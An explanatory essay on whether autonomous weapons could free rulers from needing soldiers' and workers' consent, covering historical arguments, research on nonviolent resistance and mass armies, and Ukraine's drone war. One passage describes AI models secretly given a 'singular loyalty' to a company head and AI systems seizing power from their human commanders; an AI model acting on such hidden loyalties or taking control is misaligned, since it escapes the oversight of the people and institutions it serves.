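# Could robot armies and nuclear weapons let a wealthy few rule everyone else?

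## The argument that robot armies would end the power of the many

Rulers have always needed other people to fight and police for them. Some writers argue that armed robots could end that need by doing the work of soldiers or police with few or no people taking part. Whoever owned the robots, they argue, could then rule without caring what anyone else wanted. The argument is about wealth as well as weapons, because the same progress in AI that might replace soldiers might also replace workers.

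The American economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), an essay on his blog, Noahpinion. The news site Quartz ran it under the title *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*.

Smith starts on a battlefield in 1400, where a farmer with a gun and two weeks of practice shoots a nobleman who has trained all his life to fight on horseback. From then on, Smith argues, victory went to whoever could motivate large numbers of ordinary people, which gave ordinary people political weight. He grants that Stalin and Mao built tyrannies on mass support, but argues that even they had to win people over, and that their regimes softened once people had had enough. Tanks and bombers did not change this much because they cost so much to use. Guerrillas with cheap rifles could still make the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq ruinously expensive for the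 United States.

Smith thinks that armies of autonomous drones may one day be "cheaper than infantry at any scale". Scale matters because if robots beat infantry only in small, costly units, a large enough crowd with rifles can still make the fight not worth having. If robots are cheaper at every size of force, no crowd is large enough to do this, so the few could do as they liked to the many and a shift in public opinion would no longer threaten them.

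The usual answer to robots taking jobs is to tax the owners and pay everyone else, but Smith doubts that owners with private armies would accept the tax. He compares their position to the resource curse, in which governments that live on mineral income tend to answer less to their citizens, and gives Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran as examples. His essay ends with the rich in walled compounds, robots guarding every farm and mine, and a starving crowd outside. He admits that this sounds like science fiction. He is also unsure how much the gun did to free people, and says the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship may have done more.

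Smith now dates the essay to 2013, but it must be from March 2014. In it he mentions a US Army proposal to replace thousands of soldiers with robots. Ackerman reported that proposal in *U.S. Army Considers Replacing Thousands of Soldiers With Robots* after General Robert Cone raised it at a symposium, and the Army's own account of Cone's remarks, Army News Service's *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say* (2014), is dated 22 January 2014. Smith also asks readers to imagine the venture capitalist Tom Perkins with a drone army. Perkins became notorious for a letter to the Wall Street Journal about the treatment of America's rich, which Bessette (2014), in *Tom Perkins*, dates to 24 January. One bibliography lists Smith's blog post under 11 March 2014, and a reply, First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014), followed on 17 March.

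### Pilots, mutinies and a rule of Orwell's

Others had already made much of this case. In June 2013 the thriller writer Daniel Suarez gave nearly the same history in a talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. He said that castles and armour let a few people dominate, that gunpowder gave the advantage to larger numbers, and that leaders who relied on more of their people began to share power with them. He argued that robots that need very few people could reverse that.

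Suarez distinguished remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons. A person makes the targeting decisions for a drone such as the American Predator or Reaper from a distance, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each attack. The same machine can work either way. Suarez pointed to sniper stations on the border between the two Koreas that could identify a human target and fire on it automatically. Soldiers kept the final decision only because their commanders preferred it. He expected that preference to weaken, partly because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and partly because drones were already recording far more video than people could watch.

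The difference between piloted and autonomous drones matters politically because pilots, like other soldiers, can refuse orders. A simultaneous attack by a thousand piloted drones needs roughly a thousand pilots, while the same attack by autonomous drones needs someone to give the order and a crew to maintain the drones.

Suarez wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, but thirteen years later states still have none. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American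 and Russian opposition.

By the start of July 2013, Suarez's talk had prompted a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Near-Term Risk* makes a point that Suarez had left out. A would-be tyrant has to persuade human soldiers first, because they can mutiny, but drones need no persuading. The tyrant's fear is defection, which means that soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out orders or change sides. Smith's worry is about the public's power to resist a ruler, rather than the loyalty of the ruler's own forces.

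George Orwell had proposed a broader rule in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the weekly Tribune on 19 October 1945. He suggested that, with some exceptions, ages whose dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives common people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because it was good enough to win with and simple enough to make almost anywhere. In his view, every advance since the rifle had favoured the state, and the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries could afford to build, might finish the process by "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt".

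Orwell thought popular power was already dying in 1945, while Smith sees it as still strong in the age of the AK-47. The guerrilla wars that followed Orwell's essay support Smith on this point.

Drones complicate Orwell's rule, though. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so by his rule it should be a democratic weapon. The military scholar T.X. Hammes reached roughly that conclusion in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (2016), where he wrote that advances in robotics, AI and related fields were giving new military capabilities to ever smaller groups, and even to individuals.

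Orwell's rule combines the price of a weapon with the number of people needed to use it in large quantities. The two went together with rifles, because each rifle needs a person willing to carry it, but someone who buys ten thousand cheap autonomous drones can use them with far fewer people. Orwell's point about industry still applies, since the drones have to be manufactured. In *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, a May 2026 post on Noahpinion, Smith notes that almost all the lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors used in drones come from China, so a drone can be cheap to buy but very hard to make from scratch. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent LessWrong restatement of the argument, thinks the future depends on whether the dominant military unit becomes a young middle-class engineer with a drone or an AI executive with a multibillion-dollar model.

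### The case in six premises

Each of these writers argues part of a longer case. With a nuclear step added, it runs as follows:

1. Rulers have needed many people to use force for them, and this need has limited what they could do.
2. Machines can replace those people.
3. Machines can control a population as well as win battles.
4. A wealthy few would command the machines.
5. The few would not need the many as workers.
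6. Nuclear weapons would keep outsiders away.

Premise 3 is stated separately because a force that can destroy a tank column may not be able to make people pay taxes or go to work. Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that the hard part of an occupation is legitimacy, people's belief that a government has the right to be obeyed, and sees no reason why robots would produce it better than riflemen.

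People who accept different premises should expect quite different futures. The claim that no revolt or mutiny could remove a ruler depends on premises 1 to 3 and applies whether or not the ruler is rich. Premise 4 makes it a claim about the wealthy. Premise 5 means that people can no longer resist by striking. Without it, a ruler who wants a working economy has to keep most people alive and reasonably willing to work, however many robots he has. The mass killing of the poor, which the writer Peter Frase calls exterminism, therefore requires premise 5 as well as the first three. It also requires a motive, which none of the six premises provides. Smith's claim that the Robot Lords would have the guns "Forever" depends on premise 6, because otherwise foreign powers could step in.

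A technological reset, in which most or all of humanity loses industrial technology, does not follow from the list. A nuclear war might cause one, but then the weapons would have failed to keep outsiders away. A ruler who chose a reset would give up the factories that make his robots.

The argument requires all six premises to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. This is easy to overlook when every premise seems plausible. The premises are not really independent, though, because software good enough to police a city could probably do much of its office work too. Premises 3 and 5 are therefore likely to come true together or not at all, which raises the figure somewhat.

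### Who the few would be

Smith imagines rule by a propertied class, whose income and power come from owning firms, machines, land or computing equipment rather than from their own labour. The economist Arnold Kling replied at the time, in *If you are worried about inequality now*, that simple repression by people who own drone armies had a low probability, since they would also be fighting other people who own drone armies. Smith's essay overlooks this problem and treats the rich as a single bloc. Rival owners with private armies would resemble the lords of feudal Europe, where his essay begins, and some of them might want allies among the poor. His scenario also requires governments to let private citizens own armies.

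A head of state needs no such permission. A president or dictator already commands the army and the police, and machines would give him forces that do not defect. *Near-Term Risk* describes such a tyrant, and a more recent LessWrong post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, is also mainly about governments. It argues that a government that uses fewer people for surveillance, policing and war has "fewer people whose refusal can constrain it". The post's author does not expect a dictator to command a wholly robotic army in person, because machines still need supply chains and maintenance. This version of the argument does not involve private wealth, so it does not need premise 4.

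The head of a single AI company could gain power without owning any weapons if other people used the company's models to run their weapons and offices, and he had secretly given those models a singular loyalty. AI systems with a singular loyalty obey one person or small group above the law and the institution they serve. Researchers at the institute Forethought study both this case and the head-of-state case as AI-enabled coups. One of them, Rose Hadshar, thinks a small elite might not even need a coup. As Qureshi summarises her view in the introduction to a podcast interview, elections, courts and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect, because even the largest projects would not need human workers.

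In all three versions, people give the orders and the machines obey. In an AI takeover, AI systems would seize power for themselves, from their owners as well as everyone else. Smith said explicitly that he feared the Robot Lords, not Skynet, the rebel AI of the *Terminator* films. The two dangers call for different and partly conflicting remedies, since perfectly obedient machines would remove the danger of a takeover but would also serve a robot lord. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti suspects that power will first go to the few humans who command the AIs that run the killing machines, and that the AIs will sooner or later usurp them.

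### What Smith says now

Smith declared his earlier forecast "utterly vindicated" in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* in November 2025. By then, drones were causing most of the daily casualties in Ukraine, although critics had told him that jamming would defeat drones and that they would never have the firepower to matter.

He counts the military half of the essay as proved right. He reprints long extracts from it but stops just before the passage in which robot armies make People Power obsolete, and the Robot Lords never appear. By his own account, even the military half had not fully come true, because he had predicted autonomous drones cheaper than infantry and he writes in the same post that humans still pilot them. Six months later, in the May 2026 post, he reported that AI guides drones to their targets and often picks the targets. Holding territory still took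 people, who hid in dugouts for months at a time. AI did not yet direct large numbers of drones in concert, though he expected it to "very soon".

He now focuses on how nations adapt. In the 2025 post he describes three great waves of war in the last thousand years: the Mongol conquests, the wars of the 1600s and the world wars. Each came well after its main weapons first appeared, once societies had reorganised to make full use of them. Gunpowder states, for instance, had to tax and borrow on a new scale. He expects countries that reorganise around drones to benefit in the same way, and he thinks China is ahead because it has mastered every part of the drone supply chain. By May 2026 he described the democracies as "laid bare and helpless" before the autocratic powers and called for a supply chain independent of China.

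Smith does not take back the older fear in either post. He still expects war to need more capital and less human labour, which was why he feared the rich in 2014, but he now uses this to argue that America should build factories. He comes closest to the old subject when he says that Chinese-style control of the internet may be the only way to hold a modern nation together, though he hopes it is not.

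Others have partly agreed with his military claims. In *CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong reposted the May essay and called it "more than half-right," but wondered what war would look like when both sides knew how to use drones. He suggested that ground robots might decide who wins, since somebody or something has to occupy the ground. Writing for the US Army War College in August, Mandle (2026) denied that drones had made conventional armies obsolete and thought that any real revolution might depend on full autonomy. The political argument also depends on full autonomy, because an army of piloted drones still needs people to operate it.

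## Why rulers have needed many people to use force

A ruler who depends on other people to use force can lose power in two ways. His soldiers may refuse to use their weapons, and his subjects may revolt. Each danger makes the other worse, because a crowd has a far better chance against soldiers who will not shoot, and soldiers are more likely to waver when they face a large crowd.

Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. If they stopped serving him, he would fall. La Boétie attributed their obedience partly to habit and partly to profit. He wrote that five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, so a great many people have something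 to lose if he falls.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed because there are so many of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant subjects' belief that their government has a right to rule and that they are better off under it. He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

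La Boétie thought a tyrant needs the support of the whole people, while Hume thought the support of his guards could be enough. Robots would most directly threaten the limit on rulers' power that Hume described, since a ruler would not have to win over robot guards.

### Leipzig and Beijing

Two communist governments faced huge unarmed crowds in 1989, and only East Germany's gave way. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Three days earlier the city's newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. But some militiamen stayed away, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for a decision. When none came in time, he let the march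 pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

The men on the spot in Leipzig had no clear order to shoot and did not want to be the ones to give it. Although this was not strictly a mutiny, a ruler who needs people to use force is also vulnerable to this kind of hesitation, which is much more common than open rebellion.

In Beijing, too, the first attempt to clear the streets failed. The government declared martial law on 20 May, and crowds surrounded the army's trucks and argued with the soldiers until they pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. The leadership replaced him and brought in units from across the country, perhaps 200,000 soldiers. On the night of 3 June they shot their way into the centre of the city, with Xu's old army doing some of the heaviest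 shooting, and killed at least several hundred people.

Two hundred thousand soldiers is a lot of people, but it was only about one in five thousand Chinese. The Chinese government needed enough units that would obey that night, and time to find them, but not the consent of most of the population or even of most of its army.

The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared these two uprisings and four others in *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), and concluded that the loyalty of the troops was the most important difference between the uprisings that failed and those that succeeded. Several things made loyalty more likely in Beijing than in Leipzig. China's leaders had settled on force by June, while East Germany's leaders hesitated and the Soviet government had made it clear that its troops would stay in their barracks. Many of the soldiers in Beijing came from far away, and their officers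 had kept them from the news. Leipzig's militiamen worked in local factories and could expect to meet the marchers again the next day.

A soldier also has to guess what other soldiers will do. If he refuses orders alone he may go to prison, but if everyone refuses he may be a hero, so an army that seems loyal can stop obeying within a day. Civilians face a similar problem. In *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, Cmarmitage cites the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of why governments fall so suddenly: people who fear the state hide what they think, and once enough of them stop hiding it, the rest quickly follow.

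Rulers have long looked for enforcers with no ties to the people they may have to shoot. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they are meant to control, and adds that autonomous weapons would allow the same thing at scale. Bahrain's monarchy did this in 2011, when mostly Sunni forces, many of them from abroad, put down a mostly Shia movement. The historian Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, pointed out that Vladimir Putin had fought in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from Russia's periphery, and had largely spared Moscow and St Petersburg. Machines would suit this purpose better than any of these recruits, because they have no ties to anyone.

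### How often the crowd wins

In 2006, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth still believed that only violence had brought about major political change. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan then collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory (Harvard Gazette, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*, 2019). In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Chenoweth and Stephan argued that unarmed campaigns do better largely because they are more likely to make a government's supporters and security forces change sides. Unarmed campaigns also attract more people and give the government less excuse for violence.

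In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) examined a larger set of 565 campaigns that began and ended since 1900. A campaign counted as a success only if the government fell or the territory became independent within a year of the campaign's peak. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. To show how nonviolent campaigns succeed, Chenoweth cites Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

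Soldiers and police do not always refuse orders to attack protesters. Peace Science Digest, which summarises Chenoweth's research, reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some form of lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Mass killing was less common. Between 1955 and 2013 it occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones. Most governments, then, can find someone to shoot at an unarmed crowd, but they have more trouble finding people who will keep doing it until the crowd gives up.

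Cmarmitage's essay also repeats a figure from the original data, that defection by security forces made a campaign 46 times likelier to succeed. It would be a mistake to rely on that figure, because soldiers often desert a government when they can see it is losing, so defection is partly a result of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it. Chenoweth and Stephan have also issued corrected tables for their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

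Other researchers question the whole comparison. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the main results but asked whether the data leave out campaigns that attracted little attention. A nonviolent movement that fails within a month is easy to miss, and each one missed makes nonviolence look more successful than it is. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results and that others disappeared after modest changes to the statistical models. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns do substantially better. In August 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan released a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

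The argument about robots can hold whether or not Crabtree and Holbein are right, because it requires only that crowds sometimes beat governments and that human soldiers are part of the reason. If they are right, unarmed crowds have no special power to win soldiers over, but governments still lost to a fair number of both armed and unarmed campaigns. These percentages exaggerate the danger to an average ruler, though, because they cover only places where a large campaign had already started, and most unhappy populations never start one.

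Nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often than they used to. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent succeeded, and in the 1990s as many as 65 per cent did. Since 2010, Chenoweth found, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth and Christopher Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the start of the decline to 2001. The *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard's Ash Center reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010, though that figure covers a narrower kind of movement than Chenoweth's count.

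Chenoweth grants that governments have learned better ways to defeat movements, such as planting agents who provoke them into violence before they have broad support. But Chenoweth mostly blames the movements. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Movements also now rely on marches and neglect strikes, which hurt a government more. Whatever the cause, human police and soldiers did almost all the work of defeating these movements, so the limit on rulers was already weakening before robots had any part in it.

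### When revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put the threat of revolt into a simple inequality in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Divide a society into the rich and the poor. The rich hold a share θ of its income, which leaves the poor with 1−θ. If the poor revolt they take everything, but the upheaval destroys a share μ, so they end up with 1−μ. Revolt pays if 1−μ is greater than 1−θ, which comes to the same thing as

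θ > μ

The rich therefore have most to fear in a very unequal society where a revolt would not wreck much.

Suppose the rich hold 60 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent, so θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.3. The poor have 0.4 now and would have 0.7 after a revolt. To prevent a revolt, the rich have to raise the poor's share to 0.7, which leaves the rich with 0.3, half of what they started with.

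This version assumes that a revolt always succeeds. Adding a chance of success, p, is an illustration and not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's inequality, but it brings the soldiers back in. If the poor get nothing when a revolt fails, then revolt pays if

p(1−μ) > 1−θ

When p, the chance that a revolt succeeds, is 1, the result is the same as before. When p is 0.5, the poor can expect 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from a revolt, which is less than the 0.4 they already have, so the rich need to concede nothing. The poor break even when p is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Above that point, each ten-percentage-point fall in p reduces what the rich must concede by seven per cent of the society's income.

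So a robot army could change politics without being invincible. In this example, cutting the chance of a successful revolt from certainty to a little over one half would be enough to remove all the bargaining power that the poor had from the threat of revolt. An economy that could run without the poor would also change θ and μ.

The inequality simplifies real revolts by treating the poor as a single player, when each person who joins a revolt takes a large personal risk for a tiny share of the gain. People also revolt out of anger, or for a nation or a faith, even when they can expect to lose more than they gain.

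Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites in several Western countries extended the vote to the poor because it was a concession that would be hard to undo. Once a protesting crowd goes home, the rich can take back whatever they gave it. The poor know this, so a promise of higher wages or lower rents may not be enough to end the protests, while the vote is harder to take away. By their reasoning, the rich would have no reason to offer it to people who posed no threat.

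### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

If rulers share more with people they need, they should be most generous when they need millions of soldiers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed this idea in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) explains that he thought military organisation shapes a society mainly by determining who has "the ability to use violence". He measured this with the military participation ratio, the share of a population that takes part in its armed forces. Where the ratio is high, he expected less inequality, because the people at the bottom of society are armed and their rulers need them. He also thought it mattered how easily a government can suppress its subjects. A robot army would lower participation and make suppression easier, and by Andreski's reasoning both changes would tend to increase inequality.

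Andreski compared societies, including ancient Greece, China, Japan and Rome, but did not use statistics. The best source of numbers is *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), which gathers army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It concentrates on the 443 cases in which a great power was at war in a given year and figures for its army were available.

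| Century | Average army in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three hundred years armies grew only about as fast as populations, and then the share of people under arms doubled. Onorato and colleagues attribute the increase to railways. Before railways, an army had to take its food from the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. They tested this explanation by looking for jumps in the share at particular dates. After 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, the share rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, it fell by a similar amount, though there have been few great-power wars since then to judge by. They found no jump after 1789, when the French Revolution is said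 to have created the nation in arms.

Their figures leave out domestic police, who matter greatly to a ruler's control of his own people. They include foreign soldiers, whom early modern rulers hired in large numbers. Half the Dutch army was foreign at one time, and in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. These governments needed many soldiers, but because so many were foreign, they owed their own subjects very little in return for military service.

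Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, two of the three researchers, had already asked what people got in return for mass service. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they argued that mass war, rather than the vote or the rise of left-wing parties, explains the large increases in taxes on the rich. The First World War is their clearest case. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book, reports that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the war, and from 10 to 17 per cent in countries that did not.

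Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, extended the comparison to twenty countries between 1800 and 2013. Mass mobilisation was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate, depending on the statistical model. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. In Britain, a person with an income of £50,000 paid about 8 per cent of it in tax in 1913 and about 51 per cent in 1918, while the share paid by someone with £100 rose from about 5 per cent to 10. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

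*The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* argues that, among the countries that mobilised, those whose factories and buildings were badly damaged in the wars raised taxes on the rich much less, because they needed capital to rebuild.

It is also unclear why the rich paid. Scheve and Stasavage think people were persuaded that if the state conscripted the young, it was only fair to tax the rich more heavily. They coded speeches on income tax in the British Parliament and found that such arguments for compensation rose from under 6 per cent of fairness claims before the war to 62 per cent during it. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than persuasion, though he admits he can't tell which account is right. The rich had most of the capital, but the state was suddenly short of people, and most people were not rich. Neither account explains very well why taxes stayed high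 for so long. America's top income tax rate was above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War, and fell to 70 per cent just as more troops were going to Vietnam.

Which of these two accounts is right matters a lot for a world of robot armies. If the taxes came from a sense of fairness, voters could still be persuaded to tax the owners of robots, perhaps on some new ground. If Hemel's suspicion is right, the rich paid the taxes to get soldiers, and they will not pay for soldiers they do not need. Hemel's account makes it much easier to justify Smith's doubt that Robot Lords would accept a tax.

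### Did guns make democracy?

Smith's account, in which the gun gave ordinary people political weight, doesn't explain the long delay between the spread of guns and democracy. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* notes that longbows, pikes and guns had clearly ended the mounted knight's dominance by about 1500, and asks why democracy hadn't followed. For most of the next three centuries, Europe had more absolute monarchs, who also had guns.

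Guns alone do not seem to have made rulers depend on the population at large. A king could fight with a small army of poor men and foreigners, and deter desertion with savage punishments. He began to need the wider population only when railways let him feed a mass army. Onorato and colleagues found that, apart from Prussia and a brief French experiment in 1793, truly universal conscription arrived in Europe only late in the nineteenth century. Before that, a wealthy Frenchman could pay someone to serve in his place. Mass military service and mass voting then spread at roughly the same time, and Harold James argues that both world wars gave more people the vote because governments had to reward soldiers and their families.

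This reply keeps the link between armies and democracy but no longer treats the gun as its cause. It also doesn't explain some early cases. Before railways had produced a mass army anywhere, France gave all men the vote in 1848, and most American states had already dropped property requirements for white men. Orwell's claim that the musket made the American and French revolutions possible may still be true, but the military participation ratio rose too late to have caused them.

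Stalin and Mao pose a different problem, because they had some of the largest armies in history and their soldiers got no say in government. Smith's answer was that even they had to win people over. Mao did reward his peasant soldiers in a way, since the Communists were breaking up the landlords' estates and handing out the land while they fought. In the 1950s, after winning the war, the party took the land into collective farms, which is a good example of Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises.

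Scheve and Stasavage's figures suggest that a mass army gives people leverage mainly where they already have some means to use it. In one of their models, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in countries without them. In their other model, the increases were about 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Scheve told Stanford News (2016) that democracies with strong norms of equality were much more willing than other governments to respond to mass mobilisation by taxing the rich. The data cover twenty countries but not the Soviet Union or China, so they are only indirect evidence about Stalin and Mao.

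The number of soldiers may never have mattered most. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thinks that liberty arises when the best soldiers are a trained and fairly prosperous yeoman class, too large to ignore and educated enough to organise, rather than a mass of interchangeable peasants. The commenter cites Athens, where the voters were the heavy infantry. Someone else replies that Athens also depended on its warships, whose skilled rowers were often poor. The blogger Ian Welsh, in *The Technology of Violence and its effect on prosperity and freedom*, adds the Swiss pikemen and the citizen legions of the Roman Republic, and notes that political rights in such places often went to the fighting men and almost nobody else. He concedes that Sparta and imperial Rome also fought with close-ranked infantry but were nothing like democracies.

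The modern figures cannot settle this, because universal conscription brought the middle classes into the ranks at the same time as it raised the numbers. But service alone does not guarantee a reward. Black Americans fought in both world wars and came home to segregation. Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights "convertibility", and treats the participation ratio as just one of five things that affect it. If the yeoman theory is right, ordinary people could keep some power in an age of drones as long as armies needed a large class of skilled operators and engineers, but they would lose it once the machines could run without those people.

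The end of the mass army is a bigger problem for Smith's argument than its late beginning. Armies have been shrinking as a share of population since about 1970. Taxes on the rich did fall, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect, but democracy spread to dozens of countries in the following decades. If popular power had depended on mass armies, it should have declined with them. A likely explanation is that rulers who no longer needed a tenth of the population in uniform still needed their remaining soldiers to obey. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 to its own junior officers, and the East German forces in Leipzig were not a mass army. Defection is therefore a better guide than the participation ratio to what robots would change, and the first five decades of smaller armies offer little reassurance about armies with hardly anyone in them.

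Democracy may also have causes that have little to do with soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives two, one of which is that people will pay higher taxes to a state they feel is theirs, so democracies can afford more. Long before universal suffrage, European kings called assemblies because it was easier to collect taxes that their subjects had agreed to. On this account, a ruler with a robot army would still have to bargain as long as his income came from other people's work.

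The other explanation is peaceful turnover. In a democracy, a movement strong enough to have a chance in a civil war usually also has a chance in an election, so it has little reason to fight. This explanation depends on the military one, since the losing side accepts an election partly because the result is a rough guide to how a fight would go. If machines did the fighting, the losers could learn very little from the vote count about who would win.

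## How far machines have replaced soldiers in war

No country yet has an army with almost no soldiers, but the war between Russia and Ukraine has gone further in that direction than any earlier war. Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). In September, drones caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, or 32,739 out of 46,230, according to Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

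Some Ukrainian claims are higher. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) put drones' share of Russian losses at more than 90 per cent in June, and Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a similar figure from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Fedorov was counting strikes, many of which hit vehicles or nothing at all, so his figure may be compatible with the 70 per cent. The lower figure is safer because it comes from two published counts, though both are Ukrainian. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. The ministry requires video of every strike as a check.

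President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are small. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

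So far these drones have replaced tanks and shells more than they have replaced soldiers. Ground robots come closer, because they do jobs that people used to do on foot. They carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. At that rate, the number doubled about every four months. Most of these missions took supplies to the front or brought wounded soldiers back.

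Ukraine's ground robots probably do mostly logistics and evacuation rather than combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) applies the first figure to Ukraine's most robot-heavy units in general, but Bidochko, its source, gives it only for that brigade. Another formation, Khartiia, also reported that logistics came first but gave no percentage. UNITED24 Media mentions only "dozens" of robot assaults, and even a hundred would be fewer than one in a thousand of the 111,377 missions between January and August.

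### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots, with no soldiers alongside them, against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays the channels' account of the robots' weapons: two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives and were meant to blow themselves up at the Russian positions.

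The Russians said their reconnaissance had spotted the robots and drones had then stopped them by flying into them or dropping munitions on them. According to 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), Russian war correspondents still called the attack an "alarm bell" because Ukraine had until then used ground robots mainly for logistics.

The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), called it the first assault in history by robots alone. It argued that the precedent mattered more than any strip of woodland, because no Ukrainian infantryman took part and so none died. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) accepted that the Russian drones had won but thought the next 28 robots might get through.

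It was not really the first, since Khartiia had carried out a fully robotic operation in late 2024 and another brigade had attacked with three robots in May 2026. Its size was new, if the Russian channels counted correctly.

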